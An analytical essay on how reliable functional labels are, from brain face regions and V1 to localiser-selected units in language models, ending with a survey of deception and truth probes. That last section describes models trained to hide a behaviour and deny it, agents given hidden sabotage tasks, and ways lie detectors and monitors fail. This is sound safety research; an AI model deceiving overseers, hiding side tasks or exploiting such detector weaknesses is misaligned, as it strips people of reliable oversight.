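The studies of the FFA and the food regions average over many neurons. Recordings from single neurons in monkeys show more variety. McMahon, Russ and colleagues (2015), in *Single-unit activity during natural vision*, recorded from a "face patch", a small region identified with fMRI, while macaques watched videos of social scenes. Each neuron responded consistently when the same video played again, but the neurons differed a good deal from one another. The two strongest patterns they shared accounted for only 24% of their common activity.

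The strongest pattern depended on distance as well as on faces. Close-ups of faces evoked the largest responses, while distant faces had little effect or even suppressed activity. Close-ups of the animals' hindquarters had just as little effect, so the patch wasn't simply responding to large objects. McMahon and colleagues suggest that it may specialise in how faces fit into the layout of a social scene. A localiser that shows every face at the same size would have correctly identified the patch as responding to faces, but could not have revealed the effect of distance.

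A label could also fail when an animal moves its eyes. In most experiments a picture appears wherever the animal is already looking, but in everyday life the animal moves its eyes to look at things. Xiao, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Feature-selective responses in macaque visual cortex follow eye movements during natural vision*, let 13 monkeys look freely at thousands of natural images. They compared each neuron's preference for faces when an image first appeared with its preference after the monkey had moved its eyes. Only 39 of 2,683 face neurons (1.5%) differed significantly between the two conditions. Across a larger group of neurons in and around face patches, the two measurements correlated at 0.63. Large changes in selectivity therefore seem to be rare, though noise could have hidden small ones, and it could also have lowered the correlation.

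### Simple patterns and the primary visual cortex

Labels have done less well in the primary visual cortex, or V1, the first part of the cortex to process what the eyes see. The classical description of a V1 neuron is that it responds to an edge or a striped pattern, called a grating, with a particular orientation at a particular place. A common model, which *Adaptive Filtering Enhances Information Transmission in Visual Cortex* describes, has two steps:

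filter output = sum of L(x) × S(x) over all positions x

response = f(filter output)

S(x) is the brightness of the image at position x, L(x) is the neuron's receptive field (how strongly brightness at each position excites or inhibits the neuron), and f is a curve that turns the weighted sum of brightness into a firing rate. The full model also sums over the recent past. If the model is right, a researcher can measure L with any suitable set of images and then predict the neuron's response to all others.

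A neuron's measured receptive field depends on the images used to measure it. David, Vinje and Gallant reported in 2004 that natural stimuli alter the receptive fields of V1 neurons. In anaesthetised cats, researchers alternated natural scenes with random visual noise and found about twice as many filters per neuron with the natural scenes. The neurons' higher firing rates didn't explain the difference, which the researchers attribute to certain features that reach much higher contrast in natural scenes than in noise. The neurons may therefore have had the extra filters all along, but nothing in the noise was strong enough to reveal them. Random tokens can similarly hide an attention head's other functions.

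The classical description partly holds. *Processing of visual statistics of naturalistic videos in macaque visual areas* fitted eight groups of image statistics to the responses of 963 V1 neurons. For 449 of them (47%), the group describing orientation and fineness of detail had the largest weight, as the classical description would predict. The other neurons may also be sensitive to orientation, since the study counted only the group with the largest weight for each neuron.

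The results in mice were more discouraging. The Allen Institute for Brain Science recorded nearly 60,000 neurons in six visual areas of 243 awake mice as they viewed gratings, noise, natural photographs and film clips. When its researchers grouped the neurons by which stimuli they responded to reliably, most of the groups responded to only some kinds. A neuron's response to gratings was therefore a poor guide to whether it would respond to a film. De Vries (2020) explains in *A Large-scale Standardized Physiological Pipeline Reveals Functional Organization* that researchers had previously assumed that responses to gratings capture the key features of what a neuron does, and that any deviations are relatively minor.

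The largest group of neurons didn't respond reliably to any of the stimuli, and its share was larger in higher visual areas. The headline of Technology Networks' *Nine Out of Ten Visual Neurons Don't Work the Way We Thought* is fair only if the nine include both these neurons and those that respond to the "wrong" stimuli. The unresponsive neurons responded no more reliably to natural images than to gratings, so the artificiality of gratings can't be the only reason for their unreliability. Michael Buice, one of the institute's researchers, warned that mouse vision might be very different from human vision.

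### Artificial or natural stimuli?

Results like these bear on a long argument about which stimuli researchers should use. *A natural approach to studying vision* (Felsen and Dan, 2005) argued for natural ones. The goal is to understand how the brain processes what an animal encounters in its environment, but most ideas about sensory processing come from simple stimuli that vary in a few controlled ways, and Felsen and Dan doubted that this approach was enough by itself. One reason is that simple stimuli are too uniform. *Linking normative models of natural tasks to descriptive models of neural response* points out that natural scenes moving at the same speed differ from one another far more than the moving dots and stripes of a typical experiment do. A neuron that seems to signal speed reliably in the laboratory may therefore do so much less reliably for natural scenes.

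Rust and Movshon defended artificial stimuli in an essay called "In praise of artifice". The technical part of the case against natural images is that their correlations make it hard to tell what a neuron responds to. Suppose that a neuron responds only to pixel 1, and that the brightness of neighbouring pixels has a correlation of 0.9. If a researcher averages the images, weighted by how strongly the neuron responded to each, the result will be bright at pixel 1 and 90% as bright at pixel 2, which has no effect on the neuron at all. In random noise, only pixel 1 would stand out. The researcher can correct for the correlation, but this relies on images in which the two pixels differ. If each pixel has a variance of 1:

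variance of (pixel 1 − pixel 2) = 2 × (1 − correlation)

This is 2 in noise but only 0.2 in the natural images, so the natural images contain much less information about which of the two pixels matters.

A model can also do well on natural images for the wrong reasons. *In Praise of Artifice Reloaded* examined a model of human vision that researchers had fitted to people's quality ratings for a database of natural images. The model got some basic effects wrong, including how one pattern makes another on top of it harder to see. Artificial patterns revealed the fault and suggested how to repair it. The natural images had not, presumably because they seldom isolate that effect.

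The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. *Narrowing the gap between analytically convenient and naturalistic stimuli* argues that both want to describe how a system behaves over a wide range of inputs, using stimuli that engage its normal mechanisms. *Do we know what the early visual system does?* (2005) says that researchers understand the visual system once they can predict its responses to arbitrary stimuli, including natural ones, and either side could accept that standard. The research on food regions is a good argument for using both natural and controlled stimuli. Earlier experiments with pictures of food had found responses in parts of these regions. Experiments with natural photographs then showed that food predicts the regions' activity better than colour does, and experiments with controlled greyscale pictures showed that food activates similar regions even without colour.

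### What distinguished the labels that held?

The face, place and body labels had two advantages. First, their localisers compared responses to several meaningful categories, so the most obvious alternative labels had already been tested. Experiments with gratings and patches of colour can't reveal a preference for food, because those stimuli vary in only a few ways. Second, the labels described only the average response of a whole region. The receptive field of a V1 neuron is supposed to predict that neuron's response to any image, which is a much harder test. Even within a face patch, McMahon and colleagues found that "responds to faces" only roughly describes some neurons.

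These advantages don't guarantee success, since AlexNet's "face units" came from the same kind of comparison and failed. The labels of the three regions also held up only as descriptions of what the regions respond to. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* trained networks on a wide range of natural images, without labels or any special pressure to recognise faces, and face-selective units still emerged. These networks predicted the responses of the brain's face regions better than a network trained only on faces did. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* fitted networks to the brain's responses while withholding all images of a region's preferred category, and most of the networks still preferred that category.

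Face regions may therefore respond to general visual features that rarely occur together in natural photographs except in faces. If so, the label "face area" is reliable for ordinary scenes but could be wrong for an artificial image that combines those features without showing a face.

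## What happens when the brain-imaging localiser is applied to language models?

Researchers have run functional localisers on language models using the same sentences and stories that neuroscientists show to people in scanners. Ablating the units a localiser selects for language does far more damage than ablating random units. The results for social reasoning and mathematics are much less consistent, and some findings change when researchers rank the units differently.

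### Sentences against non-words

The brain's language network is a set of areas, mostly in the left hemisphere, that respond more to sentences than to lists of made-up words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, looked for a counterpart in language models:

1. They gave each model 240 twelve-word sentences and 240 strings of twelve non-words, such as "ot momp vo detlerence".
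2. They recorded the activation of every unit at the last token. A unit here is one number in the residual stream after a given layer. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model has 32 layers with 4,096 numbers each, so it has 131,072 units.
3. For each unit, they used a t-test to compare the size of its activations on the two kinds of input.
4. They kept the units with the highest t-values, from the top 0.125% to the top 1%, and called these the model's language network.
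5. They set these units to zero, tested the model on three language benchmarks, and repeated the test with equally many random units.

The t-value compares the difference between the two averages with the variation among inputs:

t = (mean on sentences − mean on non-words) ÷ √(variance on sentences ÷ 240 + variance on non-words ÷ 240)

These are the average scores over ten models and all three benchmarks:

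| Share of units ablated | Language units | Random units |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| 0.125% | 61.0 | 73.1 |
| 1% | 44.8 | 70.9 |

The damage was also obvious in the models' output. Mistral-7B normally continues "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog", and it still did so with a random 1% of its units removed, but with its language units removed it wrote "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". The selected units also responded more strongly to new sentences than to scrambled words, equations or computer code.

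The selected units clearly contribute to language tasks, but "language" may not be the right name for what they do. People with damage to the brain's language network can often still do arithmetic, but AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that a model without its language units can't understand the question, so it fails any task given in words. The units might be needed for language in particular or for processing any text.

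The procedure also selects a "network" even if none exists, because some units always make up the top 1%. The case for a language network therefore depends heavily on the ablation.

### Did the ablation only remove outliers?

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) argue in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that the ablation doesn't establish a language network either. Some units have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and just rounding their values can ruin a model. Hanna and colleagues think a method based on differences in activation tends to pick these outliers. Setting them to zero would then harm the model whatever their function, because it puts the model in a state that real inputs never produce.

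The first half of this argument seems hasty. Multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 would multiply both the numerator and the denominator of its t-value by 20, so t would stay the same. The localiser selects an outlier unit only if the unit reliably responds differently to sentences and non-words.

The second half is stronger. Zeroing a selected outlier may harm the model far more than the outlier's role in language would explain. Random units are a poor control for this, because if a model had ten outliers, a random 1% of its units would include none of them about 90% of the time. AlKhamissi and colleagues also didn't match their random units to the selected ones by layer.

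Some of their results for individual models fit the outlier explanation. Zeroing 46 units in Gemma-2B lowered the average score from 69.7 to 45.4, whereas zeroing 163 units in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lowered it only from 77.1 to 75.4. Ablating a random 1% of Gemma-2B's units also cut its score on one grammar benchmark from 80 to 66, perhaps because one of the three random draws included a few crucial units.

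Hanna and colleagues instead compared circuits in five models with two to eight billion parameters. They found circuits for "formal" tasks, which require grammar or word meanings, and "functional" tasks, which require facts or reasoning. If a model had a single language network, the circuits for formal tasks should share many connections. The median overlap (Jaccard index) between them was only 0.15, compared with 0.11 between circuits for formal and functional tasks.

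Running each circuit on the other tasks gave somewhat better evidence of a division. Median faithfulness was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks. Across the two groups, it was 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. The difference is consistent, but even within a group, a circuit for one task typically recovered very little of the model's performance on another.

### Units for grammatical agreement

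A narrower localiser gives more specific labels. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) used pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they are grammatical, with 1,000 pairs for each of 67 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they looked for the 1% of units whose activations differed most between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

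They first checked whether the selection was repeatable. When they split the pairs in half and ran the localiser on each half, 63% to 95% of the selected units were the same, depending on the phenomenon. When they used only grammatical sentences and randomly labelled half "ungrammatical", the overlap was 1.03%, about what two random selections would share. This confirms that large activations alone aren't enough to get a unit selected, though some of the units selected with the real labels could still be outliers.

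The researchers then ablated the units and measured accuracy on the held-out half of the pairs. Accuracy fell by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 when they ablated random units. Ablating the selected units still reduced accuracy more than ablating random ones when the researchers replaced activations with their averages instead of zero, which partly answers the outlier objection. But the drop ranged from 20.9 points in a Gemma model to 0.8 in a DeepSeek model. The phenomena with the most repeatable units also did not show the largest drops, so a localiser can find the same units every time even if they have little effect on accuracy.

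The main finding was that different kinds of agreement, such as subject-verb ("the keys are") and determiner-noun ("these men"), shared 15% to 23% of their selected units with each other but only 6% to 8% with other phenomena. Agreement in Russian and Chinese showed the same pattern. Phenomena in other linguistic categories did not share units in this way. Those grouped under "quantifiers", for instance, had almost no units in common, although each had a repeatable set of its own. "Agreement units" therefore seems a reasonable label, while "grammar units" would be too broad.

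### Theory of mind and mathematics

Theory of mind is the ability to reason about what other people believe, want or intend. To find units for it, AlKhamissi and colleagues used a brain localiser with ten stories about false beliefs and ten about outdated photographs or maps. Both kinds of story require understanding that something misrepresents the world, but only the false-belief stories involve a mind. For mathematics, they compared 100 hard sums with 100 easy ones.

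By their own count, the theory-of-mind units looked specialised in four of ten models and the mathematics units in three. The accuracies on questions about false beliefs, after ablating 1% of units, show how much the models differed:

| Model | Intact | Theory-of-mind units ablated | Random units ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 79% | 64% | 70% |
| Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct | 51% | 18% | 18% |
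| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 82% | 77% | 47% |

In the Qwen model, ablating random units did far more harm than ablating the units the localiser selected. In the Phi model, the two ablations were equally harmful, but both improved its answers to questions about true beliefs. This suggests that the damaged model was simply giving one kind of answer more often.

In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 11 language models and five models that also take images, ranging from 3 to 90 billion parameters. As a second control, they ablated the least active units. Across the benchmarks, ablating the selected units did not reduce performance significantly more than either control did. On one set of mathematics problems, ablating the least active units reduced performance significantly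 more than ablating the selected units. Ablating the units from the mathematics localiser also reduced performance on all three theory-of-mind benchmarks more than ablating the theory-of-mind units did.

The original results for these two abilities therefore give little reason to trust the labels, possibly because ten stories of each kind are too few to separate thousands of units from noise. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, wrote much larger localisers, with 100 items per condition. In some pairs, both items use exactly the same story. In one such story, a computer glitch turns a fair offer of money into an insulting one, and the model has to say either what the recipient believes or how much money they end up with.

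Tsvilodub and colleagues also selected a unit only if its difference between conditions was statistically significant, so a localiser could return fewer than 1% of units. For most localisers, the selected units still distinguished the two conditions on new items in at least eight of ten cross-validation rounds. A stricter version, which required a unit to distinguish *every* pair of target and control conditions, succeeded in five to seven rounds.

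Across 20 models, ablating the selected units reduced performance on theory of mind and on pragmatic reasoning, such as recognising irony. It did only slightly more harm than ablating units that did not distinguish the conditions. On the scale of the researchers' statistical model, the effect on theory of mind was 0.25 compared with the intact language model and 0.06 compared with the control ablation. Much of the damage seems to come from ablating that many units, regardless of which ones.

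Only three of the eight localisers clearly or marginally outperformed the control on both abilities. The localiser for communicative intentions was not among them, although it seemed the most relevant to pragmatic reasoning. Two of those three also selected units that mattered for tracking objects, which false-belief stories usually require. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that social and pragmatic reasoning may both depend on object tracking. If so, "theory-of-mind units" could be a misleading name for units that help a model track objects.

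### Ranking units by their effect

A localiser ranks units by how differently they respond, but a unit can respond differently without influencing the output. In August 2026, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, reported how much the choice of ranking matters in an audit of 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. One of their tests looked for neurons specialised for Chinese or English. They ranked neurons by activation multiplied by gradient, which estimates how much a neuron affects the model's loss, and ablated the top ones for each language:

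Chinese selectivity = rise in loss on Chinese − rise in loss on English, after ablating the "Chinese" neurons

English selectivity = rise in loss on English − rise in loss on Chinese, after ablating the "English" neurons

If Chinese and English selectivity are both positive, the result is a double dissociation, which neuroscientists regard as good evidence that two functions depend on different parts. Chinese selectivity was significantly positive in all 17 models, but English selectivity was in only five, so only those five showed a full double dissociation.

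Wu and colleagues also calculated the interaction, which is the sum of the two selectivities. It was significantly positive in all 17 models, and they conclude that each ablation harms the targeted language more in every model. A positive interaction can't support that by itself, because the sum can be positive when one selectivity is negative. In Llama-3.1-70B, the estimates were +8.8 for Chinese and −4.2 for English, which sum to +4.6 even though ablating the "English" neurons appears to have harmed Chinese more than English. A positive interaction means only that the two sets of neurons differ in the expected direction overall.

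They then ranked neurons in nine of the models by how much more active they were on one language than on the other, which is closer to the brain-imaging method. Chinese and English selectivity were now each significant in seven of the nine models. Wu and colleagues say the asymmetry flipped, but by these counts it disappeared. The choice of ranking could therefore change the conclusion about which language has its own neurons.

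Ranking by effect has also produced the clearest evidence of specialisation so far. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks. Each problem had an altered version with a different right answer, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". They scored every neuron as follows:

score = (activation on the original − activation on the altered version) × sensitivity of the answer to the neuron

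They took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task, replaced their activations with those from the altered version, and measured the fall in accuracy on every other task:

| Source of the ablated neurons | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | Under 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
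| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |
| Average | 25.9 points | 2.5 points |

This design largely addresses the objection about outliers, since ablating neurons that were essential to everything would also have harmed performance in the other domains. Mean and zero ablation also gave similar results. Larger models may explain part of the improvement over earlier studies, but probably not all of it, because Jamaa and colleagues got poor results in models with up to 90 billion parameters.

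The two studies of language also found units that behave very differently. Models couldn't handle any question in words without the language units of AlKhamissi and colleagues, but when they lost the language neurons of Han and colleagues, they made grammatical errors and mostly kept their ability to reason. Both results can be right, because the studies ablated different fractions of different kinds of unit in different models, but the word "language" in a label specifies little about what the units do.

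Han and colleagues still relied on diagnostic tasks. They used short problems, mostly constructed for the purpose, and kept only those for which the model answered both versions correctly. None of these studies estimated the natural share of the units they labelled.

### How brains and models compare

Neuroscientists had good reasons for using localisers, but several of those reasons are weaker for models:

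| | Brain imaging | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest part measured | A voxel with hundreds of thousands of neurons | One unit |
| Position of a part | Varies from person to person | Identical in every copy of a model |
| Evidence from removing a part | Mostly strokes, injuries and magnetic stimulation | Ablation of any set of units, as often as needed |
| Amount of input | Typically 96 sentences and non-word strings per session | Millions of ordinary texts |
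| Change over time | Gradual learning and ageing | Retraining at any time, and new kinds of input after release |

The main argument for localisers in 2006 was that a brain region lies in a slightly different place in each person. This doesn't apply to copies of one model, because a unit has the same layer and number in all of them, and a researcher who has found it once can find it again without a localiser. Separately trained models are more like different people. Unit 500 in one has no particular relation to unit 500 in another, so a localiser is a sensible way to look for counterparts.

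Brain regions also have borders, and neighbouring neurons tend to respond alike, which gives some independent reason to treat a region as a single thing. Ordinary language models have no such layout, so their "language network" is a list of units that passed a threshold. In *TopoLM*, Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024) trained a model with an additional objective that placed similar units close together on a grid, and a language localiser then found clusters. Even in this model, units that prefer nouns or verbs clustered only moderately when the researchers looked at single units, but strongly when they blurred the activations to imitate a brain scan. Brain imaging could therefore make a region look more uniform than it is.

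Like a brain region, the set of units a localiser selects in a model can mix different functions. A localiser that keeps 1% of the units in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model returns about 1,300 of them, and ablating them together doesn't show which ones matter or whether they all matter for the same reason. Researchers can test every unit individually if they have enough time, whereas they can't look inside a voxel in a brain scan.

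Circular selection is as easy in models as in brains. When Wu and colleagues picked the neurons most selective for individual concepts, the neurons' selectivity was about 6 standard deviations on the data used to pick them and about 2 on new data. On the new data, some were less selective than neurons picked for meaningless concepts. Testing a model on new data takes very little effort, so there is little excuse for measuring selectivity on the data used for selection. But new sentences from the same template protect only against noise, not against selectivity that depends on the template.

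The critics' objection about context applies fully to models. A unit that distinguishes sentences from non-words at the end of a twelve-word string may not do so in the middle of a long conversation. Limited scanner time was a reason not to test every combination of conditions in people, but a developer could measure the same contrast in a model in hundreds of contexts.

Names become established in both fields before the evidence justifies them. An article from EPFL, the Swiss university where most of the team behind the language localiser worked, describes the experiment as removing "the Language Network in the LLMs". It compares the result with a stroke, after which people often have severe language impairments "while everything else is intact". The localiser paper reports that this separation is not evident in the models, though the article leaves open whether a model that also takes images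 would keep its other abilities.

Another example is "hallucination neurons", a name researchers gave to neurons whose activity predicts that a model will state something false. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) re-examined these neurons and found that they came from clusters of highly correlated neurons. The usual way to select them is to train a linear probe that may use only a few neurons, which tends to pick an arbitrary member of each cluster. The selection was only moderately stable when the data was resampled, and no single neuron was predictive in every domain. The paper presents this as a refinement of the original claim, and at least one neuron remained predictive across datasets and models. But the name suggests that a specific neuron has a specific function, when another neuron in the same cluster might have been selected instead.

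Stability is less assured in models than in brains, because a developer can retrain a model after a researcher has labelled its units. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that language units were spread similarly across the layers before and after chat training. This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show that they were the same units.

A label can also become more or less accurate without any change to the model if users start sending different text. The invented head from the beginning did induction on 4% of tokens and had a natural share of 37.5%. If users began pasting in long log files, so that induction was useful on 20% of tokens and everything else stayed the same, its natural share would rise to 75%. The opposite change would make the label less accurate, and no test run before release would have detected it.

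## Do deception and other safety labels hold outside staged examples?

Some safety researchers hope to catch dishonest models by monitoring a direction in activation space that they label "deception" or "truth". These directions often separate lies from honest answers almost perfectly on examples similar to those used to find them. Many fail on examples staged differently, and few researchers have tested them on unstaged lies. Labels for simpler things, such as emotions in text or requests for help with a cyberattack, have been tested more on natural data and have been more reliable.

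### How to find a deception direction

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe a common recipe:

1. Take a simple factual statement, such as one about the size of the blue whale.
2. Present it as the model's own reply, once after the instruction "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" and once after the same instruction with "a deceptive person".
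3. Record the residual stream at every token of the reply except the last five. The recording then stops at about "The blue whale is the", before the statement has become true or false.
4. Train a linear probe to predict from these activations which instruction came first.

The linear probe gives each reply a score:

score = w · x + b

Here x is the activation vector averaged over the reply, w is the direction found in training, and b is a constant. Researchers label w "deception" and use it to score replies that the model wrote itself. They usually report the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest reply. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

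The training pairs leave open what the linear probe has learned, because several things differ between the two sides at once:

- Falsehood: the model represents what it is saying, or is about to say, as untrue.
- The instruction: the model has been told to deceive, whatever it then says.
- Role-play: the model is playing a character other than its usual assistant.
- Style: the reply has the wording or tone that tends to go with lying.
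- Intent: the model is trying to mislead someone.

Natarajan and colleagues favour the view that deception probes detect intent to deceive. They trained 2,000 linear probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, facts, layers and choice of tokens. The wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the set of facts for only 2.5%. This is good evidence that the probes don't depend on particular facts. But the wording would also matter most if the probes had learned only to recognise the instruction, so the result doesn't show whether they detect the instruction or the intent.

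The detectors did much worse on ten sets of replies that the model wrote itself. With the standard pair of instructions, their average AUROC was 0.689. On one set, in which the model was pressured to contradict facts it knew, the AUROC was 0.374, so the detector tended to rate honest replies as more deceptive than lies. Using the pair that did best on a small validation sample raised the average to 0.721.

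Natarajan and colleagues also wrote 23 pairs of instructions, most about a particular kind of deception, such as bluffing or concealment. Picking the best pair for each test set gave an average of 0.797, but this is too optimistic because they picked and scored the pairs on the same data. They sensibly advise developers to match the detector to the threat they care about. Experiments on synthetic data suggested that a developer who knew the type of deception in advance could often achieve similar gains.

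In nine of the ten cases, linear probes trained on part of the test set scored at least 0.993 on the rest. The activations therefore contain enough information to tell the two groups of replies apart, but the probes could be relying on any difference between the groups.

### True statements that defy an instruction

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested the falsehood reading more directly, using true and false statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and descriptions of ethical and unethical behaviour. In Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe trained on any one type worked well on the others, so the direction it learned is unlikely to depend on a particular subject.

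The same linear probes did little better than guessing on two other tests, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In the first, a test of flattery, Ying and colleagues asked the model a science question, then asked it again with a note from a user who claimed to have a PhD and preferred a different answer. They counted the reply as a lie if the model switched to the user's answer.

In the second test, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and the reply was either true or false. Ying and colleagues counted the *true* reply as the lie because it defied the user's request. With that scoring, a detector would have an AUROC of 0 if it perfectly detected falsehood and 1 if it perfectly detected disobedience. The actual AUROC was 0.55, which is far from both values.

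When Ying and colleagues trained one linear probe on all the sets together, it did well on all of them, and they conclude that a general truth direction exists. "Truth" is a questionable name, because to do well the probe had to classify true statements as honest in most of the sets but as dishonest after the instruction to pretend. "Meets the user's expectations" doesn't fit either, since flattering answers meet those expectations but counted as lies.

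The general direction may also have little to do with how the model produces its answers. Pushing activations along it made the model slightly worse at favouring correct answers, while pushing them along directions from a single domain made it better. So there is evidence that the general direction responds to something related to truth, but not that it helps the model answer truthfully.

Chat training made flattering lies harder to detect with linear probes trained on the other types of statement. The probes' AUROC on flattering lies was 0.74 in the base version of Llama-70B and 0.62 in the chat version. Someone who had validated the label in the base model would have overestimated how well it worked in the chat model.

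### Lies and truths from the same character

Role-play is a serious complication for deception labels because people often ask models to play characters. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) gave three models 15 personas who reject established facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from *1984*. They collected 8,916 answers, half from the personas and half from the models' ordinary assistant. They counted a persona's answer as a lie if it contradicted what the assistant consistently said.

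They tested eight earlier detectors in two ways. At first, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so a detector could succeed just by recognising the persona prompt. They then placed both the true and the false answers after the persona prompt. A further test set truth against obedience. It asked, for example, for 7 + 6 in square brackets and compared "(13)", which is correct but disobedient, with "[11]". These are the AUROCs for some of the detectors on Llama 3.3 70B, where a score below 0.5 means that a detector tended to rate false answers as more honest than true ones:

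| What the training examples compare | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | Correct answer disobeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" after honest and dishonest answers | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Characters with a reason to be honest or to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
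| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New detector: true and false statements, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Much of the first two detectors' success came from the prompt. When both answers followed the same prompt, these detectors favored the persona's falsehoods. This is evidence against the view that they detect falsehood, and it fits better with the view that they detect instructions or role-play.

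Von Klinski and colleagues suspect that many detectors confuse honesty with obedience, which would explain the last column but not all the results. The detector trained on replies to the same prompt did worst of those shown when the correct answer disobeyed. It still ranked the personas' answers well, even though a true answer disobeys the persona prompt too. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" detector scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar ones, but only 0.171 on answers under the same persona prompt, so some other confusion must be responsible there.

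Their own detector did better because its training data included instructions to give the wrong answer, so truthfulness and obedience conflicted in those examples. They acknowledge that this makes its perfect score on the obedience test unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 on personas is more impressive because its training data contained no personas.

Whether a model's answer should count as a lie when it is playing a flat-earther depends on what the detector is for. Von Klinski and colleagues count it because the user reads the same false content whatever the reason for it. A company looking for models that deceive their users would call it a false alarm if the user had asked the model to play a flat-earther.

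All these exchanges had a single turn. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a model can represent information as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end, or the reverse, apparently as it takes on a role. The change mostly affected information relevant to the conversation. A detector that works on the first reply could therefore fail on a later one about the same subject.

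### The same words as a lie and as an honest answer

Style is hard to rule out as an explanation unless the lie and the honest answer use the same words. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) used cases where Llama-3.3-70B gave the same response, "I do not know the answer", which was a lie in some cases and true in others.

They found their directions by having the model play deceptive and honest characters, then subtracting the honest group's average activations from the deceptive group's. The directions seemed to work very well at first. The UK AI Security Institute has released answers from the same model, labelled by whether the model believed what it said. The main persona direction separated 1,730 lies from 498 honest answers in this dataset with an AUROC of 0.977. A linear probe trained on pairs of instructions scored 0.971, so the role-play made no clear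 difference.

In the test on lies about knowledge, one of the persona directions detected denials, whether or not they were honest. It flagged 88% of the lies, 95% of the honest denials and none of the honest answers that claimed knowledge. Al Zami and colleagues then kept only replies with exactly the same wording. On these, the three main persona directions scored between 0.71 and 0.72, within the range for random directions, which reached 0.733.

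They had more success with a direction for what the model knows. They wrote 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, followed every question with the same scripted denial, and compared the activations. This direction scored 0.793 on the identical replies. It also beat the random range on Mistral and narrowly on Qwen, but not on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies. The direction may measure knowledge, but the lies and the honest denials answered different questions, so a difference in subject could also explain the result.

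Another way to separate lying from obeying an instruction is to train the dishonesty into a model. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to have a hidden behaviour and deny it. One assumes the user is a woman and uses feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but says it has no information about the user's gender. Its written reasoning shows that it holds this belief. Cooney and colleagues found little evidence of such beliefs in seven earlier families of models trained to deceive, so some earlier tests may have counted sincere statements or reflexes as lies.

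Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers passed. Three detectors that didn't read the model's reasoning scored 0.81 to 0.85 on lies that models were prompted to tell, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained lies, where guessing would give 0.50. A language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82. That comparison favours the language model, because Cooney and colleagues selected models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs.

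### Does broader training data repair the label?

If detectors confuse lying with other features that accompany it in their training data, an obvious remedy is to vary those features. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) assembles 163,016 transcripts in 28 families for this purpose. It targets statements that the model believes to be false, which leaves out misleading truths and does not address intent.

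About three quarters of the transcripts end with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?". The first answer and the reply to the follow-up can each be honest or dishonest, and all four combinations occur. Because "Yes" is sometimes true and sometimes a lie, a detector can't succeed by recognising the word. Other families of transcripts include deception games, pressure to lie and agents that misreport what their tools did.

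The trained detectors then monitored agents working on computer tasks. Some agents also had instructions to carry out a hidden task. After each action, the researchers added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the detector's score for "No" with its score for "Yes". On one collection of scenarios, the best detector had an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best language model that read the agent's actions. On another, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best detector for one large agent caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage than a strong language model.

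This is better evidence than a test on more chat transcripts, since the training data contained nothing much like these long tasks. Recognising the instruction would not have been enough to tell the harmful examples from the harmless ones, because the harmless ones included steps that the same agents took before starting on the hidden task. But the result depended partly on the wording of the follow-up question. In the second collection, the researchers had to ask specifically about "a hidden side task" because a less specific question caused false positives. A developer who doesn't know what to look for can't word the question so precisely.

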